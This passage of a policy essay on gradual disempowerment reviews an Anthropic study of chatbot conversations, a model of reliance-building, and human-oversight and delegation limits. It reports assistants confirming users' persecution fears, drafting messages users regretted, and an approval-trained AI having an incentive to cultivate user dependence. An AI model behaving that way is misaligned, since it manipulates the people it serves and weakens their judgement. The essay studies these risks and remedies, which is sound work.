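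Researchers usually can't tell from a chat what a person really values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation could lead to one of these results. They compare this to a visit to the doctor, who controls the prescription and much of the information. The potential for disempowerment is always there, but a good doctor does what the patient would want. They count disempowerment as actual only when there is some sign that the harm happened, such as a user returning to say they regret sending a message.

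The study had four steps.

1. The researchers drew a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from Anthropic's consumer website, Claude.ai, between 12 and 19 December 2025.
2. A small AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and kept 110,233.
3. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential for each form as none, mild, moderate or severe. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs of actual disempowerment.
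4. The models summarised and grouped similar conversations, so that the researchers could describe patterns without reading private messages.

In the ratings for actions, asking "should I send this now?" is mild, while handing over many decisions in several parts of life is severe. The table gives percentages of the whole sample. Those in the middle column are minimums because they are based on the number of conversations the researchers grouped.

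| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% | At least 0.48% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | At least 0.53% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | At least 0.88% | 0.018% |

Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could severely distort someone's beliefs. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those about software development.

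In the worst cases, the assistant confirmed users' fears that relatives or spies were persecuting them. More often it wrote complete messages for people to send word for word to a partner. Some users later told the assistant that the message "wasn't me". Users who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept them and expressed no regret, so a company that waited for complaints would miss many of these cases. The figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low for the same reason, and because people may regret something months later without telling the assistant.

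To study changes over time, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential grew, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The sharp rise came soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the increase continued for months, and the users may have changed or become more willing to discuss personal problems. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

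Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and also to those where they seemed to have adopted a false belief. They gave fewer when they had acted on advice and regretted it. A company that trains its models to win approval could therefore make the problem worse. To test for this, the researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and used one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers during training, to choose among up to 32 replies to each. This barely changed the share of disempowering replies, so the preference model was neither encouraging the problem nor correcting it.

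### How far to trust the ratings

The larger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time. This is a weak test on a four-level scale, because rating every conversation "mild" would be within one level for all but the "severe" ones. In a separate test, the smaller model wrongly discarded about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential. The study's percentages are therefore more useful for comparing topics than as exact rates.

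The study also covers only one company's users and looks at each conversation separately. It doesn't compare the AI's advice with advice from friends, who also take sides and draft messages that are awkward to write.

More important for gradual disempowerment, the definitions hardly cover the replacement of human work by AI. A programmer who lets AI write all their code is rated "none" for actions, because the researchers treat technical work as free of value judgements. Losing a skill doesn't count either, unless the person needs it to understand the world or act on their values. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a driver who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars. These choices are sensible for a study of personal autonomy, but Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose most of their bargaining power through the replacement of their work.

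Another chatbot company could repeat the study soon, since the researchers published their rating instructions. It should ask people to re-rate a few hundred conversations, with users' permission, and report how often the two sets of ratings match exactly at each level. A public agency has no access to those conversations, but it could ask its chatbot supplier to rate those of the agency's staff in the same way.

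### When reliance builds up

A single conversation can't show whether a person follows advice more often than they did a year ago. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models this change for an AI system that can only talk. He starts with the influence coefficient, ε, which is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the AI's advice. After each message it changes as follows:

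new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.01 for every message and reliance doesn't fade, a person who starts with no reliance will follow the advice about 63% of the time after 100 messages (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63).

An AI system that developers reward for users' approval may have an incentive to build reliance, because people who already defer to it question its answers less and rate them higher. In Oberman's example, a message that builds reliance is slightly less helpful, which lowers approval by 0.1 units in that round. It also raises ε by up to 0.01, which raises approval by up to 0.01 units in every later round. Each round counts 5% less than the one before. In a session of 15 rounds, a first message of this kind gains at most 0.097 units in later rounds, which is less than the 0.1 lost. In a session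 of 16 rounds, it gains up to 0.102, which is more than the loss.

Oberman chose these numbers to illustrate the effect, so 15 rounds is not a safe limit for real products. But the example does show why a safety test before launch could miss the problem, since the same system with the same rewards behaves well in short sessions and builds reliance in slightly longer ones.

Oberman compares two safeguards, a cap and a reset. A cap keeps ε below a fixed level, which limits how much control the person can lose but leaves the AI system a reason to push towards the cap. An office might cap ε by sending only half of its files to the assistant. A reset erases the relationship after a certain number of rounds. If sessions are short enough, the AI system has no time to benefit from building reliance, but it can still strongly influence a trusting user within a session. Neither safeguard undoes earlier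 harm or restores lost skills.

The reset has another practical weakness. Oberman's result about removing the incentive assumes that ε returns to zero, but a company can wipe only the chatbot's memory. A user who has learned to trust the chatbot will still trust it the next day.

Despite these limits, an agency could use the influence coefficient. Officials would write down their own decision before seeing the AI's advice, and the agency would count how often they switched to the advice when the two differed. Suppose an official's first decision differs from the advice in 50 of 200 files. If she then follows the advice in 35 of those 50, the estimate is 70%. If the figure is 90% a year later, the agency should find out why. She may have learned that the software is usually right, so the agency would also need to plant errors in the advice to test whether she still notices them.

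Writing down a decision first may reduce reliance, so the measured figure could be lower than in normal work. That would make the measurement less accurate, though the agency might benefit from the lower reliance. Boudreaux said in the RAND interview that he sets out his own ideas before asking an AI model anything, because he worries that he would otherwise accept whatever it gave him.

### From individuals to a society

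None of these measures shows that individual reliance adds up to a loss of human influence over society, but Sharma and colleagues suggest one way it could. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people who work alone. If the people in those teams have stopped using their own judgement, more of the important work will reflect values that nobody in the team holds.

The total effect depends on whether the AI pushes everyone in the same direction. Suppose 20,000 of a million voters change their vote because of a chatbot. If half of them switch in each direction, the result stays the same. If they all switch from the leading party to its rival, they reverse a 51% to 49% result. A society is therefore in less danger when a thousand people use different advisers who make different mistakes than when they all use the same one. The rates in *Who's in Charge?* don't distinguish between these cases,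 but a company could also record which way the advice leaned.

Relying on AI might also damage the knowledge people share, even if every answer they get is accurate. In an economic model described by MIT's Shaping the Future of Work initiative, people who can rely on AI agents make less effort to learn. The knowledge everyone draws on then shrinks, because their learning used to add to it. Moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but very accurate AI leaves them worse off, and there can be a tipping point. If this theoretical result is right, better chatbots would improve the ratings in a study like *Who's in Charge?* while making the loss of shared knowledge worse.

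Conversely, a person may have true beliefs and act on their own values but still have no influence, because no employer needs their work and their vote changes nothing. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. One reader of the online post by Kulveit and colleagues repeated Christiano's objection to Critch, that aligning each AI system would largely be enough. On that view, good results for individuals would be fairly reassuring. The planning committee is a reason for caution, because three AI members that faithfully serve the companies that made them could still outvote the public's two representatives.

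Direct evidence would require following the same institutions for years. A ministry could introduce AI advice in randomly chosen offices before the others. It could then compare how often officials follow the advice, which coalitions can win, and whether the staff can still work without AI. Oberman says his safeguards protect one relationship, not a whole society, because the people who enforce a cap may also be taking advice from AI.

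### Grading the instruments

| Instrument | Who acts, and first step | What shows it done | Cost and evasion | If others do not follow | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count decisive coalitions | An agency lists its committees, members and voting rules | An auditor repeats the count from the minutes | Cheap; AI advises members instead of voting | Works in one committee | Ready to adopt |
| Check the agenda | A clerk shows members some of the options that AI rejected | A record of what members preferred | Members' time; the program may describe some options badly | Works in one committee | Ready to adopt |
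| Test whether people can take over again | An office works for a day without AI | An observed drill | Lost output; staff prepare for the date | Works in one office | Ready to adopt |
| Agency audits of new AI models | Researchers agree on test decisions | A published test that others can repeat | Moderate; models may behave differently in tests | Works for any model they can use | Needs research first |
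| Rate conversations | A chatbot company runs the published instructions on its logs | Published rates, with a sample that people have re-rated | Computing and privacy safeguards; the company decides what to publish | Covers only its users | Ready to adopt |
| Measure how often people follow advice | An agency has officials record their own decision first | Records with times, and planted errors | Staff time; officials write vague first decisions | Works in one office | Ready to adopt |
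| Cap or reset an AI adviser's influence | A company tests different limits with users | Reliance stays lower than in a comparison group | Less helpful products; users paste in old chats | Users may switch to a rival with a longer memory | Needs research first |
| Connect individual reliance to society-wide loss | A ministry introduces AI advice in randomly chosen offices | Published results over several years | Slow and costly; offices use AI unofficially | One country can run the study | Needs research first |

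Anthropic has already rated conversations on a large scale, but the method counts only as "ready to adopt" because this was a single study, not regular monitoring. An agency with time for only one of these instruments should probably have officials record their own decisions first. This requires no data from an AI company, and the results would show which committee members to count as independent votes.

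## Limiting what may be delegated to AI

The second group of remedies from 2025 would forbid some kinds of delegation to AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, limit how far AI may act alone in particular fields, and stop AI from owning assets or taking part in some markets. They also want social norms against AI systems that are too autonomous or not accountable enough. They include taxes on AI revenue in the same group, although a tax would redistribute money without changing who may make decisions.

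Each of these limits gets only a phrase in the paper, so anyone drafting a rule has to work out nearly all the details.

### What an oversight rule has to settle

A legislature would first have to say which decisions are critical. It could list subjects, such as dismissals, loans and prison sentences. Inspectors can easily apply a list, but it omits any subject the legislature forgot. The legislature could instead define critical decisions by their effects, and include any decision that nobody can undo or that costs someone more than a month's income. This covers more decisions, but an office might split one large decision into many small ones, for example by trimming a claimant's benefit a little every month.

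Anyone limiting what AI may decide also has to choose between approval and veto. Under an approval rule, nothing happens until an official agrees. Under a veto rule, the AI's decision takes effect unless an official objects within, say, two days. The difference is small when the official can keep up with the work. When the official is ill or has a large backlog, approval leaves claimants waiting for money, while a veto lets through decisions that nobody has read. Approval seems better for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as demolishing a house, but a veto may be enough when the office can quickly correct a mistake.

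The official also needs enough time to review each claim. If a benefits office decides 10,000 claims a year and she spends ten minutes on each, the reviews take about 1,667 hours, roughly one full-time job. At twenty seconds each, they take 56 hours. A rule that sets no minimum review time will tend to produce twenty-second reviews, because they take far less staff time. She should also see the claimant's own letters and payslips, since she can't tell from the AI's summary what it left out.

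Liability may be the hardest part to get right. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking at her phone, but her job was to watch a machine that rarely needed help, and few people can do that well for hours. A 2023 case involving two New York lawyers is more straightforward. A judge fined them and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. They had time to look the cases up and knew how. It seems fair to hold a reviewer liable if she had enough time, information and authority to catch the mistake. Otherwise, her employer or the software's supplier should probably be liable.

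### Rules that already exist

The European Union's AI Act is the closest thing to a general oversight mandate. It covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in recruitment, credit, education, policing and the courts. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's official text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them safely. It also calls for overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Article 26* requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

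This is closer to a right of veto than a requirement to approve, since a bank's staff must be able to reject the AI's decision on a loan but don't have to approve each one. The two articles also set no minimum time for a review. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can exempt the police and border authorities from this requirement on the grounds that it is disproportionate, so the strictest rule may not apply where the state has the most power over people.

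None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that took effect on 27 July 2026. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), lawmakers delayed because technical standards were late and countries were slow to set up their authorities. It adds that a system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt unless its maker significantly changes the design. Companies therefore have a reason to launch early. By contrast, Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much and that the EU has only gained time by delaying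 it.

Even when fully in force, the Act would protect individuals' health, safety and rights, a narrower aim than preserving people's influence over society. It would cover Hammer Co. if the company used software to choose which workers to dismiss, but probably not if it used software to set the prices, pick the suppliers and recommend closing the factory.

The EU's data protection law of 2018 gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by a machine, with some exceptions. A lender could try to avoid this by having a clerk sign whatever the software decides. In 2023 the EU's highest court made that harder by ruling that a credit agency's automated score is itself such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Legislatures elsewhere could copy this test, which depends on who really decides.

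The main commitment on nuclear weapons is a November 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. No outsider can check whether either country keeps to it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors under a 1987 missile treaty could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one by measuring its neutrons, and notes that nobody has a comparable instrument for AI. It also describes an American plan to use AI to analyse information and speed up commanders' decisions in a network that is supposed to include nuclear command. A president could keep sole authority to launch but see only the information the software selected, and have perhaps ten minutes to decide.

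Moon and Boudreaux would go further and require a minimum number of people in any group that can make a decision, starting with democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure. On the five-seat planning committee, requiring at least one person in every winning majority would limit AI members to two. Their proposal, so far only a recommendation, would base each threshold on what makes decisions in that field legitimate and how easily people could reverse them.

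### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

A rule requiring human oversight achieves little if the overseer accepts everything the AI suggests. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a category that they believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%, so even they missed over half of the errors. A real product would probably be wrong much less than 30% of the time, which would give its users even less practice at catching errors.

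The EU's safeguards may help less than they appear to. In 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues tested people in a simulated flight task, alone or in pairs. Teaching them about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing problems the system had failed to report. Pairs did no better than individuals at either task. The biometric rule requires two separate checks, which might work better than a pair working together, provided the second person doesn't know what the first decided.

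In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies require. He also feared that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed software.

People sometimes catch a machine's mistake when the stakes are very high. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles and ground radar showed nothing. A reviewer who sees only an AI's recommendation has neither the second source nor the knowledge that let Petrov doubt the warning.

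### The case for deliberate friction

Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at the company Hugging Face, argues for building into ordinary work some of the obstacles between a user and a result that technology firms usually try to remove. She told CBS News that this "strategic friction" can be good because it draws attention to problems people would otherwise miss. In practice, it means keeping people involved at steps fixed in advance. Developers could build these steps into their products, and organisations that use AI could add their own. Mitchell thinks that removing people worsens oversight and also weakens the skills of the people meant to provide it, until no one is left who can repair the system.

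A 2025 study of four Polish endoscopy centres offers some evidence of skill loss. Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. After they began using AI for some patients, they found growths in only 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. The researchers didn't assign the AI at random, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the drop. But the doctors were experienced, and the drop appeared within months.

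Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested friction directly by having 199 people choose ingredients for healthier meals, some of them with an AI adviser that was sometimes wrong. Of those with the adviser, some had to decide before they saw its advice, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. These three groups followed wrong advice less often than people who simply received it with an explanation. However, people gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A company that adds friction when its competitors don't may therefore lose customers.

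An office that measures reliance on AI by having officials write down their own decisions first already has this kind of friction. It could also have them decide one file in ten without any AI, to maintain their skills.

### Limits on action and ownership

A person can't approve every action of a fast AI system, so a rule-maker may prefer to fix in advance what the system can do alone. A company might let an AI purchasing agent spend up to $1,000 per order without approval. The agent could still place ten orders of $900, so the company would also need a daily limit. It would also need a list of actions that always require a person, such as signing a lease.

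Stock exchanges already work in roughly this way. For most of the trading day, American exchanges will stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7%. The pause gives people time to work out what is happening without making them approve each trade. A complete ban on AI in markets would be far more expensive, because programs already do much of the trading. Exchanges can easily measure a fall in an index, but a ministry that wanted to pause its AI systems when they started to behave strangely would first have to define what counts as strange behavior.

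AI systems aren't legal persons, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws to keep it that way, so preventing AI from owning assets looks simpler. However, software can control property that it doesn't own. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law might even allow a company with no human members, run entirely by software. A legislature could close this loophole by requiring every company to have a named person who can replace the software. Even then, Hammer Co.'s shareholders could own the whole company without making any of its decisions, so a ban on AI ownership is useful mainly against AI systems that become independent of any owner.

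Norms are the vaguest of the four proposals. Mitchell supports one, since she told TIME in *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* that the risk increases as people give up control to more autonomous agents. But "too autonomous" has no definite meaning until somebody applies it to a particular job. A medical association, for example, could create an enforceable rule by making it misconduct to sign a diagnosis without having looked at the scan.

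### Why Kulveit and colleagues call these limits stopgaps

All these limits mean giving up something of value. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better at the task, adding a person tended to reduce performance. As AI improves, a rule that keeps people involved will therefore sacrifice more performance, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the temptation to get round it to grow as the sacrifice does. In a January 2026 essay covered in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly wrote that AI is such a "glittering prize" that civilisation will find it very hard to restrain.

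Christiano had already warned in 2019 that states that held back on AI would fall behind. He thought that even a joint slowdown would only buy time. In a comment on *What failure looks like*, he worried that too much emphasis on robot armies would make human unity seem like "a solution rather than a stopgap". In 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch similarly argued that competitors would replace any company that refused to take part.

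Kulveit and colleagues accept both arguments, and quote a 2023 paper in which Critch and Stuart Russell say that foresight and coordination by regulators are the key to prevention. They add that a firm might delegate to AI regardless of the law, so a limit could fail even if there were only one country.

### The cost of acting alone

A small game shows the international side of the problem. Countries A and B each decide whether to limit AI. Each cell gives A's result first, then B's, and higher numbers are better.

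| | B limits AI | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A limits AI | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A does not | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B limits AI, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets 1 by limiting AI and 2 by refusing. A does better by refusing in either case, and so does B. They end up with 2 each, although each would get 3 if both limited AI.

Now suppose that a country which doesn't limit AI pays a penalty, *p*. When B limits, A compares 3 with 4 − *p*. When B refuses, A compares 1 with 2 − *p*. Limiting is better in both cases if *p* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 1.5, the game becomes:

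| | B limits AI | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A limits AI | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| A does not | 2.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Both countries now limit AI whatever the other does, and since neither refuses, neither pays the penalty.

The numbers are invented, but they show what a treaty would need. If inspectors catch half the violations, the penalty has to be above 2. If better AI raises the reward for refusing alone from 4 to 6, the penalty has to be above 3. A fixed fine would therefore deter less each time AI improved.

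Someone also has to collect the penalty, and one possible model is the EU's carbon border charge. It makes importers pay for the carbon emitted in producing goods such as steel, so that foreign producers gain less from weaker climate rules. A similar charge could apply to goods from countries that don't limit delegation to AI. But officials can estimate the emissions from making a tonne of steel much more easily than they can tell whether a person or an AI decided to make it, and the charge wouldn't remove any military advantage those countries gain from delegating to AI.

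Countries might also keep an agreement without a formal penalty, because they face the same choice every year. If A cheats and B then stops limiting too, A gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year, so a reasonably patient government would keep its word. This doesn't work if one year's lead is enough to stay ahead permanently, which is what many people in AI fear.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

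AI companies face a similar choice. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing training if its models became too capable for its safety measures, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

The game predicts this fairly well. A promise to pause is easy to make while the company doesn't expect to have to keep it. As the time to pause gets closer, the company has to compare pausing alone, which gives it a payoff of 1, with carrying on, which gives it 2. Amodei's later comments fit this reasoning. In September he told CNN that if "we go too slow", the wrong people would be in charge of the technology, as NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* reported. But a company that mainly wanted more revenue would have done the same, so the decision doesn't show which motive mattered more.

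Anthropic has kept a narrower limit on its own. Amodei says the company refused to let its existing models be used for autonomous weapons, despite legal sanctions, and that no other AI company did the same. This shows that a company can act alone. Refusing was probably easier than pausing, because the refusal lost Anthropic some customers and brought legal trouble, while a pause would have lost it its position among the leading developers. The refusal also did not stop armed forces from buying from other companies.

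On 12 September 2026, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. Nairametrics' *Anthropic CEO warns AI race is moving faster than humanity can control* (2026) reported that he blamed commercial incentives for a race to the bottom, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with him. Amodei's plan includes common limits on the speed of development and outside evaluators with the same access as employees. The evaluators could make it easier to detect companies that break the limits, which is necessary for penalising them. But the companies would still need to agree on a limit, probably with a government's help to avoid breaking competition law, and somebody would have to punish violations.

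### Will people see it coming?

The main reason to hope that limits will last is Carl Shulman's 2021 argument that well-advised governments would foresee the danger and stop it. Countries have given up some technologies in advance. In 1995, for example, before armies had widely used laser weapons designed to blind soldiers, countries agreed to ban them. This was a fairly small sacrifice, since armies had many other weapons.

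However, both countries in the game foresee everything and still end up with 2 each. Foresight helps if it leads them to set up a penalty, or if it changes what they think the outcomes are worth. If leaders learned that unlimited competition is worth 0 instead of 2, a country facing a rival that refuses to limit AI would prefer to limit its own, because 1 is better than 0. But it might wait for the rival to go first, and going first would help very little if the rival's AI could ruin both countries anyway.

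The AI companies show that foresight achieves little without a penalty. In September 2026, a few days before Amodei's appeal, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Anthropic went on building AI even though people there saw the danger clearly enough to estimate its probability. Still, neither Coxon nor Hubinger was describing a slow loss of influence, which is harder to see and which some leaders might welcome.

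### The dispute of November 2026

Two months later, AI leaders argued publicly about how much people should ever hand over to AI. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would and should safely pass authority to superintelligent AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, had just written that nobody should accept a "handover" of society. Altman had said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, said that expecting a handover was extremely common among AI safety researchers, though not all of them thought it would be good.

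Amodei called the suggestion that he wanted people to surrender their free will absurd. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* printed in full, he wrote that the case against autocracy applies equally to government by AI, however efficient. He distinguished this from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where he thought the benefits were often large. He said that his rivals sold much the same automation as Anthropic while repeating slogans about human control. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, he had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI.

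His distinction is sensible, but it doesn't solve the rule-maker's problem, because gradual disempowerment happens largely through tasks. Software might summarise the letters a minister receives, estimate the costs of each option, draft the bill and predict how voters will react, while the minister still signs the bill. At some point, though, the minister no longer decides anything by signing, and a law would have to say which of these tasks must stay with people.

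Amodei accepts that some tasks may need limits. One is building the next generation of AI, which Anthropic doesn't expect Claude to do safely without meaningful human supervision or understanding. Yet Anthropic says Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September, The Straits Times reported. Supervision may still be adequate if programmers review the code well. Anthropic could test this by planting errors in the code, as an audit office might do in a benefits office, and publishing how many its staff caught.

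### What a stopgap could buy

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates institutions that neglect slow problems and keep delegating to AI. People's ability to govern fell below the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as a right to contest decisions. Sahoo concludes that governments should accept deliberate slowness, protect the budgets of bodies that work on long-term problems, and reserve some decisions for people because the ability to deliberate weakens with disuse. The figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they illustrate a delay but don't predict its length.

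Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks red tape is doomed in the long run but crucial in the short run. That seems about right, since a ten-year delay would be valuable only if people used it to find something better instead of treating the rule as a solution. Limits can also protect the people who would have to find that alternative, because a country that has kept trained judges, doctors and officials can still change its mind about delegating their work.

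### Grading the limits

| Limit | Who acts, and first step | What shows it done | Cost and evasion | If others do not follow | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight of high-risk AI | The EU applies its existing law; others can copy it | Named overseers, review times and planted errors | Staff time; quick signatures, and systems launched before the deadline | Works at home; firms may move | Ready to adopt |
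| Minimum number of people in a decision | A legislature sets a threshold for one kind of committee | Minutes and voting rules | Slower decisions; members copy the AI's advice | Works in one committee | Ready to adopt |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Nuclear states keep the launch decision with people | No outsider can check yet | Little lost speed; AI selects what leaders see | Useful even for one state | Needs research first |
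| Deliberate friction | An employer has staff decide before they see AI advice | Records with times | Slower work; staff write vague answers | Works in one office; customers may prefer faster rivals | Ready to adopt |
| Automatic halts in share trading | Exchanges stop trading after a large fall | Public record of each halt | Missed trades; traders use other markets | Works on the exchanges that join | In use |
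| Limits on AI agents in other fields | A firm sets spending totals and lists forbidden actions | Tests that try to break the limits | Lost speed; agents split up large actions | Works in one firm, but slows it | Ready to adopt |
| No ownership of assets by AI | A legislature requires a named person in control of each company | A public register | Cheap; people lend their names | Companies may register elsewhere | Ready to adopt |
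| Norms against over-autonomous AI | "Society", with no stated first step | Unclear | Cheap to endorse and easy to ignore | Weak | Only an aim |
| Agreed limits with a penalty | Governments or companies, with no agreed limit or penalty | Inspectors with access to the systems | Lost growth; secret development | Fails without the largest powers | Only an aim |

Human control of nuclear weapons gets a lower grade than its practical importance suggests, because outsiders can't verify it. It may still outlast most of the other limits, because a state that can strike back after an attack gains little by letting a machine decide faster, and so has less reason to break the limit secretly.

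## Keeping people's economic bargaining power

A law that requires people to take part in a decision gives them little bargaining power, because it doesn't make anyone need them. A nurse who earns $50,000 can join a strike that forces the hospital to cancel operations. If AI did her job and the government paid her the same $50,000, she would have the same income but could withhold only her vote.

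A remedy may therefore protect people's income without protecting their power, or the reverse. The main proposals are to build AI that works best alongside people, spread AI widely, tax its profits, and give people shares in the companies that own it.

### What oil states show, and what Norway adds

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) give two reasons why governments and firms look after ordinary people: doing so brings a return in taxes or profits, and people can threaten their hold on power, for example by voting or rebelling. AI that replaces workers removes the first reason. They call the result the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that often leaves countries rich in oil or minerals poorer and worse governed than others. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out and a state still needs people to pump and guard it.

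One proposal is to track where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies came to supply a share that large elsewhere, governments would have much less financial reason to care whether their citizens could work.

Oil money doesn't always lead to neglect, though. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat ruled each throughout. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, think rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat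 of revolt.

Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from an automated state, which could detect a revolt early and put it down with drones. The state could also withdraw its concessions once the danger had passed. Even in Oman, where the outcome was good, people got hospitals but not the power to replace their sultan.

Norway is a harder test because its people have kept both income and power. Its oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion in 2025, or more than $300,000 per person. Norway already had a stable democracy, working courts and an honest civil service when it found oil. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those with fairly strong democracies avoided this. Some researchers doubt that there is a general curse. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found no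 sign that relying on oil made them more authoritarian.

However, Norway's government never stopped needing its people's taxes and work. Drago and Laine list Norway among states that get most of their earnings from resources, but by their own figure oil supplies only about 30% of the state's revenue. Most of the rest comes from other taxes, and Norwegians still staff the government offices, the police and the army. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can survive a large income from oil, but not whether one would survive if its government needed nobody's work. It does suggest that a country should strengthen its institutions before AI profits arrive.

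### AI that works best with a person

The most direct way to preserve bargaining power is to keep people useful. Drago and Laine want developers to build tools that do part of a job and leave the rest to a person, instead of agents that do all of it. For example, software could test a thousand floor plans for an architect, who would still talk to the client and choose the plan. They also want faster ways for people and AI to exchange information, such as augmented-reality glasses.

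They don't expect this to last forever, but they hope it will give people several more years to build up skills, savings and businesses, and give voters time to react. In April 2025 they estimated that it would be almost seven years before AI could complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability.

That now looks optimistic. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026), Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated that the best closed models could complete tasks that take experts 8 to 12 hours, and that the length of these tasks was doubling every 5.5 months. At that rate, AI would go from ten-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month, or about 170 hours, in roughly two years. Mozilla counted a task as within reach if a model succeeded half of the time, which is a looser standard than 80%. Even so, the period in which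 people and AI work best together could be much shorter than Drago and Laine hoped.

Douglas suggests encouraging complementary AI by testing how well people and AI perform together. Developers compete for high scores on public tests, and most tests measure the AI alone. Testing people and AI as a team would give developers a reason to build models that ask about unclear instructions. Douglas notes that such tests cost more, because they need human participants, and that it is easier to train a model to make users think it has done what they wanted.

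The test would have to measure what the person adds. Suppose an AI system decides 80% of insurance claims correctly alone, and 88% with a claims officer's help. If she handles 2,000 claims a year and each correct decision is worth $100, she adds 160 correct decisions, worth $16,000. If the next model gets 90% right alone and 91% with her help, she adds only 20, worth $2,000. A developer that published only the team's score would report a rise from 88% to 91%, even though she had lost nearly all her bargaining power.

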